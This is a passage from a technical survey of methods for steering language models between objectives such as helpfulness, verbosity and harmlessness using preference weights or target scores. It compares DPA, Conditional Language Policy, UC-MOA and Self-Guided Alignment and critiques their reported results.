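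The comparison with SteerLM does not isolate the effect of writing weights instead of target scores, because DPA also trained on the best of many responses, while SteerLM trained on existing ones. Wang and colleagues chose SteerLM's targets by pairing each of five verbosity scores with the highest helpfulness score that accompanied it in UltraFeedback. Such a pair may come from one exceptional response to an unrelated prompt, so it may have been unattainable for many test prompts, and SteerLM might have done better with lower targets.

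The reward model that selected DPA's training data also scored its outputs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which instead uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each response with one of its own, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rank responses differently, and acknowledge that fitting one closely does not guarantee a good result with the other.

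### Adding harmlessness

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added harmlessness as a third objective and trained a smaller model, Gemma 2B, for three rounds. They generated responses to the RewardBench prompts at seven directions, with the weight on verbosity fixed at zero. A separate reward model compared each response with one from a DPO version of Gemma. The table gives DPA's win rates on two of the four prompt categories.

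| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Chat (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 46.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 47.5 | 66.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 45.9 | 65.8 |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 65.9 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 46.2 | 65.6 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 44.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 56.2 | 63.9 |

The safety win rate does not rise with the weight on harmlessness. It is lowest at the highest weight, and in 15 of the 21 pairs of settings, the higher weight has the lower win rate (Kendall's tau of −0.43). Most of the differences are small enough to be noise. The judge also measured general preference, so a safer but more evasive answer could lose. Still, the results provide no evidence that the harmlessness weight controlled safety. Wang and colleagues claim only that DPA matches or beats DPO at some directions.

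Strictly speaking, training excluded only the direction in the last row, because the helpfulness weight always had to exceed the harmlessness weight. That direction also has by far the highest win rate on chat. A single direction at the edge of the range is not enough to show how the model behaves outside that range.

### Retests outside the training range

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, retested the released two-objective model on requests for more verbosity. They used eight directions from 10 to 45 degrees, all outside the range from −45 to 0. They compared generating five responses at the requested direction with generating one response at each of five directions within 30 degrees of it. In both cases, the reward model chose the best response for the requested direction.

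GPT-4o mini usually chose the responses from neighbouring directions. On UltraFeedback prompts, their win rate was 55.1 per cent at 10 degrees and 69.1 per cent at 45. On HelpSteer2 prompts, human raters preferred them 50.6 per cent of the time at 20 degrees and 72.1 per cent at 45. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, their win rate on UltraFeedback rose only from 53.4 to 57.6 per cent.

Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage to neighbouring directions being closer to the training data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because at 45 degrees every neighbour lies between 15 and 75 degrees, still outside DPA's training range. The neighbours also give more varied candidates, which helps when a reward model picks the best one. A Mistral model with no training on weights benefited even more on HelpSteer2 prompts, with a win rate of 94.3 per cent at 45 degrees. The results suggest that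 writing an unfamiliar direction into the prompt is not the best way to satisfy it. However, the tests do not measure how DPA's scores change with the weights, and they all use directions outside the training range.

Other researchers have reused parts of DPA without retesting it. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) uses DPA's reward model to grade a method that learns separate parameter changes for helpfulness and verbosity and adds them together.

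### Weights compared with target scores

Lee and colleagues point out that a designer who uses target scores has to know the range of each reward. A score of 8 might be ordinary on one scale and unattainable on another. A designer who uses weights doesn't need to know the maximum, but the effect of a weight still depends on the reward's units. If the reward model halved its verbosity scores, a weight of −0.6 on verbosity would penalize length only half as much.

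Users who specify target scores can ask for impossible combinations. Wang and colleagues give the example of requesting a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1, to which a SteerLM-style model may respond unpredictably. Specifying a direction instead avoids impossible requests, because some response always has the highest R among those the model can produce. That response may still be long or unhelpful, and training does not guarantee that the model will find it.

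DPA and Rewards-in-Context also treat a weight of zero differently. The conversion formulas in Rewards-in-Context turn it into a request for the lowest score, while DPA leaves the quality out of the selection. A user who wants less of a quality in DPA has to give it a negative weight. The experiment with harmlessness never used negative weights for that objective, so selection never favoured a response for being harmful. At a weight of zero, however, harmfulness had no effect on selection. Wang and colleagues also warn that a reward model that fails to recognise harmful content could lead the trained model to produce it.

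The main drawback of training on weights is that it requires sampling many new responses. Rewards-in-Context can learn from existing responses, and its optional online stage generates 20,000 per round. DPA samples 16 responses for each of five directions, which comes to 80 per prompt, or roughly 2.5 million per round. A version without this sampling could select from the four responses that UltraFeedback already has for each prompt, but under the same normal distribution, the best of four is 1.03 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16.

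### Weights that are only on or off

An earlier method, Prompted-MORL from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), also put preferences in the prompt and trained on a combined reward, but its prompts had no numerical weights. It used three pairs of opposite preferences: simple or expert explanations, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations. The prompt includes a sentence for each chosen preference, and reinforcement learning maximises the average of the three corresponding rewards. Each preference is either on or off, so a user cannot indicate that brevity matters twice as much as friendliness.

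Jang and colleagues also trained a supervised version. GPT-4 chose the better of two responses according to one preference at a time, and they trained the model on the chosen response with that preference in the prompt. This is close to DPA's selection step applied to a single objective, but at test time the model had to combine three preferences it had seen only separately.

Human raters favoured the reinforcement learning version, Prompted-MORL, which won 58.7 per cent of its comparisons with the other methods on average. The supervised version won 52.2 per cent, and a model that received the same preferences without extra training won 44.7 per cent. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first two had almost equal win rates, at 52.5 and 53.0 per cent. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, and the researchers had also used them to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

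## Conditional Language Policy: weights in the prompt against weights in the parameters

A model with weights in its prompt has to learn what the numbers mean. The alternative is to apply the weights to the network's parameters, so that changing the numbers changes the network. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google (2024) compared the two approaches in *Conditioned Language Policy*, the most detailed study of collapse in models given weights in the prompt. The conference version is titled *Conditional Language Policy*, and their method is called CLP.

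Every model in the study learned by reinforcement learning, including those given preference weights in the prompt, so not all of the findings apply to SFT.

### What should carry over to supervised fine-tuning

Findings about how a network processes numbers should carry over from one kind of training to the other. In both, the weights are a few tokens in a prompt that may contain a whole news article, and the network has to learn that these tokens should affect the entire response. The size of the network and the format of the numbers should matter with either loss.

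Findings about the speed of learning may not carry over. At the start of reinforcement learning, a model that ignores the weights gives much the same responses at every setting. The only sign that the weights matter is that the same response gets a different reward when they change. The model can also do fairly well without using them. In the carpet example, if every weight is equally likely, giving everyone answer B gets an average weighted sum of 5.5, compared with 6.5 for giving the best answer at each weight.

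In supervised methods, the training responses differ with the weight setting. DPA's selection step ensures this even if the candidates don't depend on the direction, and the loss then raises the probability of every token in the selected answer. A supervised model should therefore start using the weights in the prompt sooner.

Wang and colleagues drew one set of preference weights for each batch of 32 articles, because averaging parameters once per batch takes less compute. They did the same for the prompt baseline to keep the comparison consistent. No single update therefore contrasted two sets of preference weights. A model with weights in its prompt can train on mixed weights within a batch without extra compute, so this choice may have slowed the baseline's training.

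### One copy of the selected layers per objective

In CLP, the designer selects some of the network's layers and keeps one copy of them for each objective. All objectives share the remaining layers. With two objectives, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂.
2. Average the two copies with the weights as coefficients, as in Rewarded Soups, and combine the result with the shared layers.
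3. Generate responses with this network.
4. Score each response on both objectives, take the weighted sum, and subtract a small penalty for drifting from the original model.
5. Update the shared layers as usual, and each copy in proportion to its weight.

The first copy's gradient is four times as large as the second's at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second copy does not change when its weight is 0.

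The copies start out identical, so at first the weights have no effect. Each plain gradient step changes the difference between the two copies by w₁ − w₂ times the ordinary update, so the copies move apart only when the weights are unequal.

After training, CLP averages the parameters once, according to the user's weights, before generation begins. This produces a single network of ordinary size. Unlike Rewarded Soups, which averages models only after training, CLP trains the blended models. This helps when a balanced request needs a response that neither specialist would give, as in the three-candidate example from the previous section.

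Wang and colleagues tried three versions, which copy the whole network, only the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens) or only the final layer. In their 770-million-parameter model, the attention version copied about a fifth of the parameters. With two objectives, it therefore needs about 1.2 times the storage of an ordinary model, while the full version needs twice as much as an ordinary model.

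### The prompt baseline

The baseline has no extra parameters. Its prompt begins with the name of each objective, followed by that objective's weight written five times. For example, "factuality" might be followed by 0.4 five times, and "rouge" by 0.6 five times.

ROUGE, the second objective here, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Wang and colleagues repeated the numbers to help the model attend to them. They found that repetition helped, but that adding more repetitions did not steadily improve results. They settled on five without publishing figures for other choices. Rewards-in-Context and DPA write each number once. Since repetition affects how the network processes its input, it would be easy to test in SFT as well.

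### Narrow spread on news summaries

Most of the experiments used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The models came from Google's T5 family, usually had 220 million parameters, and were trained for 30,000 steps. The rewards were ROUGE and two learned rewards, one for factual consistency with the article and one for summary quality. The consistency reward favours short summaries and the other two favour longer, more descriptive ones, so the objectives conflict.

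Wang and colleagues plotted factual consistency against each of the other two rewards. The prompt baseline produced good summaries and, like CLP, largely Pareto-dominated Rewarded Soups, which had the same total number of training steps. But the baseline's scores barely moved when the preference weights changed, while the full and attention versions of CLP had wide, evenly spaced fronts. Those versions used the same rewards, so the objectives alone do not explain the baseline's narrow spread.

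An article about the radio presenter Dave Cash illustrates the difference. With a weight of 0.8 on factual consistency, full CLP wrote, "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With 0.8 on ROUGE, it added a name and a station and got both wrong. The prompt baseline wrote the same sentence at both settings, calling him Kenny Cash and placing his first broadcast on the BBC, although it was in Canada. In this example, full CLP improved its "factuality" score by leaving out details.

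Putting the weights in the parameters does not guarantee a wide spread, because the choice of layers also matters. The version that copied only the final layer collapsed much as the prompt baseline did, and for the same article it wrote an identical summary at all three settings tested.

Wang and colleagues compared the weighted sums of all three rewards at 13 settings of the weights. Rewarded Soups did best when one reward had all the weight, as expected, because it is then just a model trained for that reward. At the mixed settings, full CLP consistently did better.

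### Model size and training time

How well the prompt baseline followed the weights depended heavily on model size. When Wang and colleagues traded factual consistency against summary quality, the 60-million-parameter baseline gave nearly the same average scores at every weight, while the 770-million-parameter baseline had a much better spread. The full and attention versions of CLP responded to the weights at both sizes. The baseline improved less regularly with size when factual consistency was traded against ROUGE, and its spread widened and narrowed unpredictably.

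More training also helped the baseline. The full and attention versions of CLP responded clearly to the weights after 10,000 steps, whereas the baseline needed about 60,000, or 1.9 million generated summaries at 32 articles per step. At 90,000 steps, three times the standard number, the baseline's spread was still narrower than that of full CLP.

The effect of model size should apply to SFT, at least in direction, because a small network that struggles to connect a few digits with the style of a whole summary will struggle under any loss. The 60,000-step figure probably won't apply, for the reasons given above.

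In a larger test, Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset, using reward models with 11 billion parameters. The full and attention versions again largely Pareto-dominated the prompt baseline and Rewarded Soups, and their scores changed smoothly with the weights. The final-layer version's scores covered only a small region. These models trained for only 6,000 steps, fewer than the prompt baseline needed on XSum, so the test does not show how well that baseline could do at this size with longer training.

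### A language model as judge

The curves are scored with the same reward models used in training. As a separate check, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the 770-million-parameter models' summaries of 2,000 XSum articles. Gemini chose the more concise summary of each pair when the weight on factual consistency was 0.8, and the better and more comprehensive one when the weight on quality was 0.8. It judged every pair in both orders. A method won on an article if it clearly won at one weight setting and at least tied at the other.

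Full CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than the prompt baseline's, and the attention version's was 16.5 points higher. Their margins over Rewarded Soups were 4.9 and 9.5 points, respectively. The final-layer version did about as well as prompting.

The rule favours models that adapt, since one fixed summary is unlikely to be both more concise and more comprehensive than competing summaries. But Gemini never compared two summaries from the same model at different weights, so a model could also win by writing better summaries in general. The first question also tests the objective indirectly, because it is about brevity when the weight is on factual consistency.

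### Which weights to train on

The results also depend on how often each combination of weights comes up in training. Wang and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random non-negative numbers that add up to one. If every objective has the same parameter β, the probability density is proportional to

(w₁ × w₂ × … × w_N)^(β−1).

At β = 1 the exponent is zero and all combinations are equally likely. Larger values of β favour nearly equal weights, and smaller values favour putting almost all the weight on one objective. The table gives results for two objectives. Its last column shows, for the carpet example, the average gain in weighted sum from choosing the best answer at each weight instead of always giving answer B.

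| β | Draws with one weight above 0.9 | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | Gain from following the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 9% | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% | 1.44 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.04 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 63% | 0.17 |

At β = 10, a model gains almost nothing by conditioning on the preference weights, so collapse is likely with either approach. In CLP, the copies also barely diverge, because w₁ − w₂ is usually close to zero.

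Wang and colleagues' advice on β seems contradictory. They warn that concentrated sampling can cause collapse, and recommend β = 1 as a default. But in the 3-billion-parameter experiment, where they tried 0.3, 0.5 and 1, they report that a narrower distribution, which they identify with β = 0.3, may improve the spread.

Most of the contradiction comes from the wording. The warning about concentration refers to large values of β, which cluster the weights around the middle. At β = 0.3 the weights cluster at the extremes, and for two objectives their standard deviation is 0.40, compared with 0.29 at β = 1. Both statements therefore support the conclusion that the spread improves as the training weights become more extreme.

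There is still disagreement about the best default β. A β of 0.3 gave a wider spread but a slightly worse front, perhaps because the model had less practice with balanced requests. As β approaches zero, every draw puts all the weight on one objective, each copy trains alone, and full CLP becomes Rewarded Soups, which did worse at mixed weights. A β of 1 is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence doesn't establish it as the best value.

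On XSum, the full and attention versions of CLP behaved similarly at 0.3 and 1, but the prompt baseline was sensitive to the choice. Putting weights in the prompt therefore adds a setting to tune, unless the training procedure chooses the weights adaptively, as some later methods do.

### Newer comparisons

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026; a different Liu-led team from the one behind Preference Orchestrator) repeated the comparison with models that receive a risk level, which is the share of worst responses that counts towards the reward. At a level of 0.2, training aims to improve the average reward of the worst 20 per cent of responses to each prompt. A risk level does not weigh one objective against another, but the network must still change its behaviour in response to a number.

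Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning at five risk levels, and tested them at those levels and four in between. The prompt version received the risk level as a number with a short explanation of what it meant, and they found that the explanation made the responses more consistent. The parameter versions still generally scored higher on positive film reviews, low toxicity and safety at both model sizes. Unlike in Google's study, changing the final layer worked almost as well as changing the attention layers.

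These results measure performance at each risk level, not spread. In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues varied the requested level but always graded the worst 20 per cent of responses. On the safety task, the score fell from 8.55 at a level of 0.16 to 6.12 at 0.46, so the number changed the model's behaviour. But they ran this test only on the attention version, so it does not show whether the prompt version ignored the number or used it less well.

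*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, November 2026) measures spread directly, on much larger models. Its method, LambdaMix, trains one low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen network, for each objective. It then mixes the adapters according to the preference weights, as CLP does with its copies. Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with a prompt version based on CLP's baseline, again using reinforcement learning.

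The table shows the spread in average helpfulness and harmlessness across eleven weight settings. The last two columns show how many times out of 20 steps a score fell when its weight rose.

| Model | Helpfulness spread, prompt | Helpfulness spread, adapters | Harmlessness spread, prompt | Harmlessness spread, adapters | Wrong steps, prompt | Wrong steps, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 9 | 3 |
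| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.43 | 3.74 | 0.46 | 4.94 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.30 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 1.98 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | 0.42 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.68 | 6 | 1 |

On Olmo, the prompt version moved in the wrong direction on half the steps, about as often as it would if the scores varied at random. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it had the highest hypervolume of all the baselines, above Rewarded Soups-style averaging. Its responses were therefore good even though the weights had little effect on them, which also matches Google's results.

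The adapters seem to respond better because training pairs each adapter mixture with the matching reward weights. In an ablation on the same model, Karouzos and Aletras kept either the mixture or the reward weights equal throughout training and varied only the other, and the helpfulness spread fell from 1.93 to less than 0.14.

The study put prompting at a disadvantage in two ways. First, each model trained on only 32,000 generated responses, a sixtieth of the number that Google's prompt baseline generated before it became adjustable. Larger models may need fewer, but a short run favours the method that learns faster. Second, in a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, every prompt asked for a "balanced operating point" before stating the weights. For the prompt version, this instruction contradicts any unequal weights that follow. The prompt version's spread on this task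 was close to zero with the 9-billion-parameter model, but because of that contradiction, the result is weak evidence about prompting in general.

### The case for prompts

The traditional argument for prompts is that they need no extra parameters. This was a strong argument against full CLP, which stores a whole network for each objective, but it is weaker against versions that use adapters. For two objectives on the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix stores 13.2 million adapter parameters and the prompt version stores 6.6 million, a difference of less than 0.1 per cent of the model. Liu and colleagues' attention version added 0.7 per cent more parameters to their larger model and increased training time by a quarter, while the prompt version increased it by 4 per cent.

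Putting the preference weights in the prompt lets every user's request run through the same network, a practical advantage that parameter counts do not capture. With averaged parameters, each new set of preference weights produces a different network, so a provider has to prepare that network or apply the adapters separately for each request. Training with prompts is also simple. He et al., who put the weights in the prompt and train with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

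The other argument is that prompting improves as models grow. Google's results from 60 million to 770 million parameters support it, but the newer results support it only in part. Across the three Qwen models, the prompt version's harmlessness spread rose from 0.15 to 0.38 and then 1.21, while its helpfulness spread showed no trend. On a task that traded off correct maths answers against following formatting instructions, the spread in accuracy was 6, 3 and 7 percentage points. The models differ in generation as well as size, so even the rise in harmlessness spread may have another cause.

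A designer can also put the weights in both the prompt and the parameters. When Wang and colleagues added the weights to the prompt of full CLP, the spread improved slightly for factual consistency against ROUGE and hardly changed for factual consistency against summary quality. Most of the control still came from the parameters.

The wide spread of results from Rewards-in-Context is still the best evidence that prompts can work for SFT. However, its prompts contained target scores instead of weights, and no one has yet run Google's comparison with supervised training for both the prompt and parameter methods.

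## Replacing the numbers with symbols or predicted scores

Two later systems keep supervised fine-tuning but no longer expect the model to follow numbers that a user has entered. Cheng and colleagues replace the numbers with a symbol in UC-MOA, because they believe that language models read continuous numbers poorly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Alignment*, have the model predict its own target scores, because they doubt that users know which scores to request. (This is another separate team whose first author is named Wang.)

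### A library of utility functions

A utility function takes a response's scores on all objectives and returns a single number for how good the response is overall. The weighted sum is the simplest example. UC-MOA normally uses ten curved functions, each a small neural network that takes scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. The networks are designed so that a higher score never lowers the utility. Cheng and colleagues add a hundredth of the average score to the output so that a higher score always raises it.

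Curved functions can give the highest utility to responses that no weighted sum would select. In the example from the section on DPA, a response scoring (0.45, 0.45) lost to one scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1), whatever the weights. If the utility is the square root of the first score plus the square root of the second, the balanced response gets 1.34 and the other two each get 1.

Training is meant to make the library varied by pushing each function away from its nearest neighbour in both values and slopes. The procedure as printed minimises these differences, which would make the functions alike, so a minus sign is presumably missing. Nobody decides in advance what each function should favour.

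### How a response gets its symbol

Cheng and colleagues give each training response the symbol of the utility function that ranks it highest. The functions can have different scales, so they compare percentiles instead of raw outputs. For each of the ten functions, they calculate the output for every response in the data and find the given response's percentile. In their example, a response's highest percentile is 67.67, on the third function, so its prompt ends with a marker and the letter c. Training then uses the ordinary SFT loss.

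The five answers to the carpet question show how this works with two functions. For simplicity, both are weighted sums, one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with 0.2 and 0.8.

| Answer | Percentile, mostly helpfulness | Percentile, mostly humour | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six careful steps | 100 | 40 | a |
| B: the main steps and a joke | 80 | 60 | a |
| C: a comic monologue | 40 | 100 | b |
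| D: a vague, flat reply | 20 | 20 | tie |
| E: two steps in a funny story | 60 | 80 | b |

Answer D is the worst on both functions but still gets a symbol. With thousands of responses, an exact tie would be rare, and a poor answer would get the symbol of whichever function ranked it higher. The symbol therefore indicates only a response's relative strength, not its overall quality. The identity from the opening section implies that a model trained on these labels gives typical responses of each kind, including poor ones. Rewards-in-Context avoids this problem because its prompts can request high scores.

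The online stage probably helps for this reason. The model generates new responses, and Cheng and colleagues train it only on those that meet a threshold set at the 70th percentile. One round improved the fronts significantly over offline training alone, and a second improved them further.

### From a user's weights to a symbol

Users do not have to know what the symbols mean. They supply weights, which UC-MOA converts linearly into target scores. It then passes the targets to all ten functions and puts the symbol of the function with the highest output into the prompt.

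The conversion from weights compares the functions' raw outputs rather than percentiles. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that rewards are more stable when the model is in use. But it brings back the problem that percentiles were meant to solve, and training for variety is designed to push the functions' values apart. If the second function in the table returned numbers twice as large, no percentile would change, so every training response would keep its symbol. Yet with target scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the system would now choose the humour symbol for every helpfulness weight up to 0.78. A function whose output is always below another's would never be chosen.

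Ten symbols also provide at most ten trade-offs. As a user gradually changes a weight, the output stays the same until the symbol changes, and then it may jump. With three objectives, ten symbols must cover the 66 combinations that weights in steps of a tenth allow. Cheng and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 functions and found that five gave a slightly worse and narrower front, while 15 improved little on ten. These results concern the quality of the front, and a user still cannot request a setting between two symbols. Adding another function would mean relabelling the data and training again.

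### The evidence for UC-MOA

Cheng and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and the same kinds of assistant and summary tasks as Yang and colleagues. In all six pairings of objectives they report, UC-MOA had a better front overall than Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups. It also took fewer GPU hours.

| Method | Assistant task | Summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.3 | 5.7 |
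| UC-MOA, offline only | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| UC-MOA, one online round | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| UC-MOA, two online rounds | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The symbols are unlikely to explain the time saved over Rewards-in-Context. Replacing a few digits with a letter hardly shortens a prompt, and both methods use ordinary SFT. However, Cheng and colleagues list 1,000 generated samples for UC-MOA's online stage, whereas Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 per round. In Yang's original runs with two online rounds, the offline stage took 35 per cent of the total time. The same share of 20.3 hours would be about 7 hours, slightly less than UC-MOA's offline stage.

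In a user study, 12 people chose between responses from UC-MOA and Rewards-in-Context to five prompts. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. These votes are not independent, because all 12 people judged the same five pairs of responses. A system that happened to produce the better joke for one prompt could win most of the 12 votes on it. If the two systems were equally good, even a win on all five pairs would happen by chance in one study in 32, whereas treating the votes as independent would put the chance of UC-MOA winning at least 46 at about one in 50,000.

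The instructions also told participants that the study was about which responses people find more humorous, before asking which they preferred. Each prompt already asked for humour or a light tone, often along with practical help. In their comments, participants tended to praise concrete advice. The study therefore offers some evidence that UC-MOA wrote better answers, but it did not test whether changing the symbol changed the answers.

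In a separate check on harmlessness and humour, Cheng and colleagues tested one symbol. They put the ninth function's symbol in every prompt and computed all ten utilities for the responses, each normalised to its own scale. The ninth function had the highest average, 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for the others. This is expected if the model follows the symbol, but it could also happen if the ninth function gives high values to most responses. To rule that out, they would have needed to measure the ninth utility again with a different symbol in the prompt. A full test would use all ten symbols and check whether each utility was highest under its own symbol.

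Cheng and colleagues also give a proof that the model given a symbol is optimal in a demanding sense that considers the whole distribution of scores, not only the averages. However, the proof assumes that the model already maximises the average of the corresponding utility function, which supervised fine-tuning on labelled responses does not guarantee.

### Is reading numbers really the problem?

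UC-MOA uses symbols where Rewards-in-Context uses numbers, but it also differs in its utility functions, labelling rule and online stage. Its better fronts therefore do not show that numbers were the problem. In one ablation, replacing the curved functions with linear ones while keeping the symbols made the fronts somewhat worse, which suggests that the curved functions contribute to the result. This is uncertain because the linear functions' weights came from points on a unit circle. If Cheng and colleagues used the whole circle, three quarters of the functions penalised at least one objective. None of the ablations compares symbols with numbers while keeping the training responses and their groupings the same.

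A developer could easily test this by training one model with the letters a to j and another with ten fixed pairs of numbers in their place. The closest evidence is the experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues described earlier, in which phrases such as "very helpful" worked better than numerical labels. But unlike those phrases, the letter c has no useful meaning for the model before fine-tuning.

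Grouping the responses could explain some of UC-MOA's advantage. If ten symbols divide 160,000 responses evenly, each symbol has 16,000 examples, while the 6,561 possible pairs of scores in Rewards-in-Context would have an average of 24 examples each. The calculation in the opening section gives a largest possible error of 0.1 nats for a label with a tenth of the data, compared with 2 nats for the rare label in that section. Coarser numerical labels would have the same benefit. But numbers have an order that letters lack, so a model could use examples labelled 1.3 to learn about 1.4.

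Cheng and colleagues cite language models' failure to tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger as evidence that models misread numbers. That comparison is hard partly because 9.11 has two decimal places and 9.8 has one. Rewards-in-Context rounds every score to one decimal place, so this particular difficulty cannot arise.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the objection better support. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two whole numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was wrong in 6 per cent of cases when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed. A model that represented numbers purely by their size should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ.

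Levy and Geva then trained probes, which are simple functions for recovering information from a network's internal activity. Probes for the separate digits recovered the complete number about 91 per cent of the time, while a similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the internal representation of one digit, the model's output changed to exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and about half of the outputs were at least close to it. The digit representations therefore have some causal role, although the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

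If models also represent target scores digit by digit, a change from 1.9 to 2.0 alters both digits, while a change from 1.0 to 2.0 alters only one. A model might then respond unevenly to equal steps. This is a conjecture, because Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers.

Later work found that models represent whole values more accurately than those probes suggested. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues built probes from many sine waves and tested them on numbers in ordinary sentences, such as quantities in recipes. In most cases, the probes identified the exact number more than 90 per cent of the time, and most of the poor results came from the first and last layers of the networks.

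Information inside a network does not always reach its output. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from their internal activity more than 93 per cent of the time. When both numbers used the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

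Fine-tuning also removed most of the errors. Llama 2 7B, the model used in both UC-MOA and the original Rewards-in-Context experiments, improved from 50.8 to 94.4 per cent on mixed notation. Rewards-in-Context uses a single notation and trains the model on it, so a basic inability to read numbers is unlikely to explain weak control.

But comparing two numbers correctly is easier than writing an answer that gets a particular score. A model may recognise that 1.4 is larger than 1.3 without having learned how the corresponding answers should differ. The Google study in the previous section found that repeating the weights in the prompt helped, which suggests that models can fail to use numbers they can read. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* suggests two other reasons for weak control over helpfulness and harmlessness: objectives pull the parameters in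 conflicting directions during training, and weighted sums have geometric limits. Curved utility functions might help with the geometric limits, but replacing the numbers with symbols would not resolve the conflict between objectives.

### Predicting scores from the prompt

Self-Guided Alignment addresses what Wang and colleagues describe as a mismatch between the distribution of scores a model is trained on and the distribution it receives in use. The target scores in a training prompt are measured from a real response, but in use someone has to choose them. A user may not know what a helpfulness of 0.8 looks like, or whether any answer to the question could have that score along with the others requested.

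The model has two outputs, or heads, on a shared network. The language head generates text as usual, and the regression head predicts a score for each objective from the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. The system adds these scores to the prompt before the language head writes the response. The prediction takes 13 to 54 milliseconds.

The training loss combines the two tasks:

L = −log p(y | x, s) + λ‖s − ŝ(x)‖²,

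where s contains the measured scores of the training response and ŝ(x) the predicted ones. The first term is the SFT loss for a conditioned prompt, and the second penalises the squared prediction error. Each training response is the one in the dataset with the highest average score for its prompt.

Wang and colleagues derive this loss by assuming that the true scores are normally distributed around the prediction with standard deviation σ, which makes λ equal to 1/(2σ²). They tried five values of λ and chose 1,000, which implies a σ of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual errors on HelpSteer2 were much larger, with one major group below 0.2 and another between 0.3 and 0.5. A σ of 0.2 would give a λ of 12.5, so 1,000 is best understood as a tuning choice that gives the regression task more influence on the shared network.

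The regression head is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to predict an average. If half the best answers to one kind of question have a verbosity of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the prediction with the lowest error is 0.5, even though that level may suit no user. The head estimates the scores that a good answer usually gets, using only the prompt, and Wang and colleagues treat those scores as the user's preference.

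Some of the mismatch remains. Wang and colleagues list the measured scores for HelpSteer2 as multiples of 0.25, but one published prediction for that dataset is 0.91, 0.92, 0.98, 0.50 and 0.56. The language head therefore receives numbers that never appeared in its training prompts.

### Higher win rates, with a different trade-off

Wang and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Reward models compared each response with a reference response on every objective. The table gives the average win rates as percentages.

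| Dataset | Plain SFT | Rewards-in-Context | Self-Guided Alignment (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 31.4 | 32.4 | 38.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 55.9 |

The new method also had a higher average than the SFT version of Controllable Preference Optimization on all three datasets. Rewards-in-Context was at some disadvantage on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 because Wang and colleagues trained it only offline on those datasets. They say the online stage makes little difference, but Yang and colleagues found that it improved the front on the tasks they tested.

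An average win rate weights all objectives equally, so it can hide a change in the trade-off. The following win rates are averages of the published HH-RLHF results over the six models, and they include a version of Self-Guided Alignment trained with DPO.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 28.4 | 61.3 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 38.9 | 57.3 |
| Self-Guided Alignment (SFT) | 55.8 | 49.3 |
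| Self-Guided Alignment (DPO) | 80.0 | 36.9 |

Each gain in helpfulness comes with a loss in harmlessness. A company that cares mainly about harmlessness would prefer plain SFT to either new version, even though plain SFT has the lowest average. With Rewards-in-Context, the company could request a different balance, whereas Self-Guided Alignment sets the balance automatically by default.

### Do the predicted scores explain the gains?

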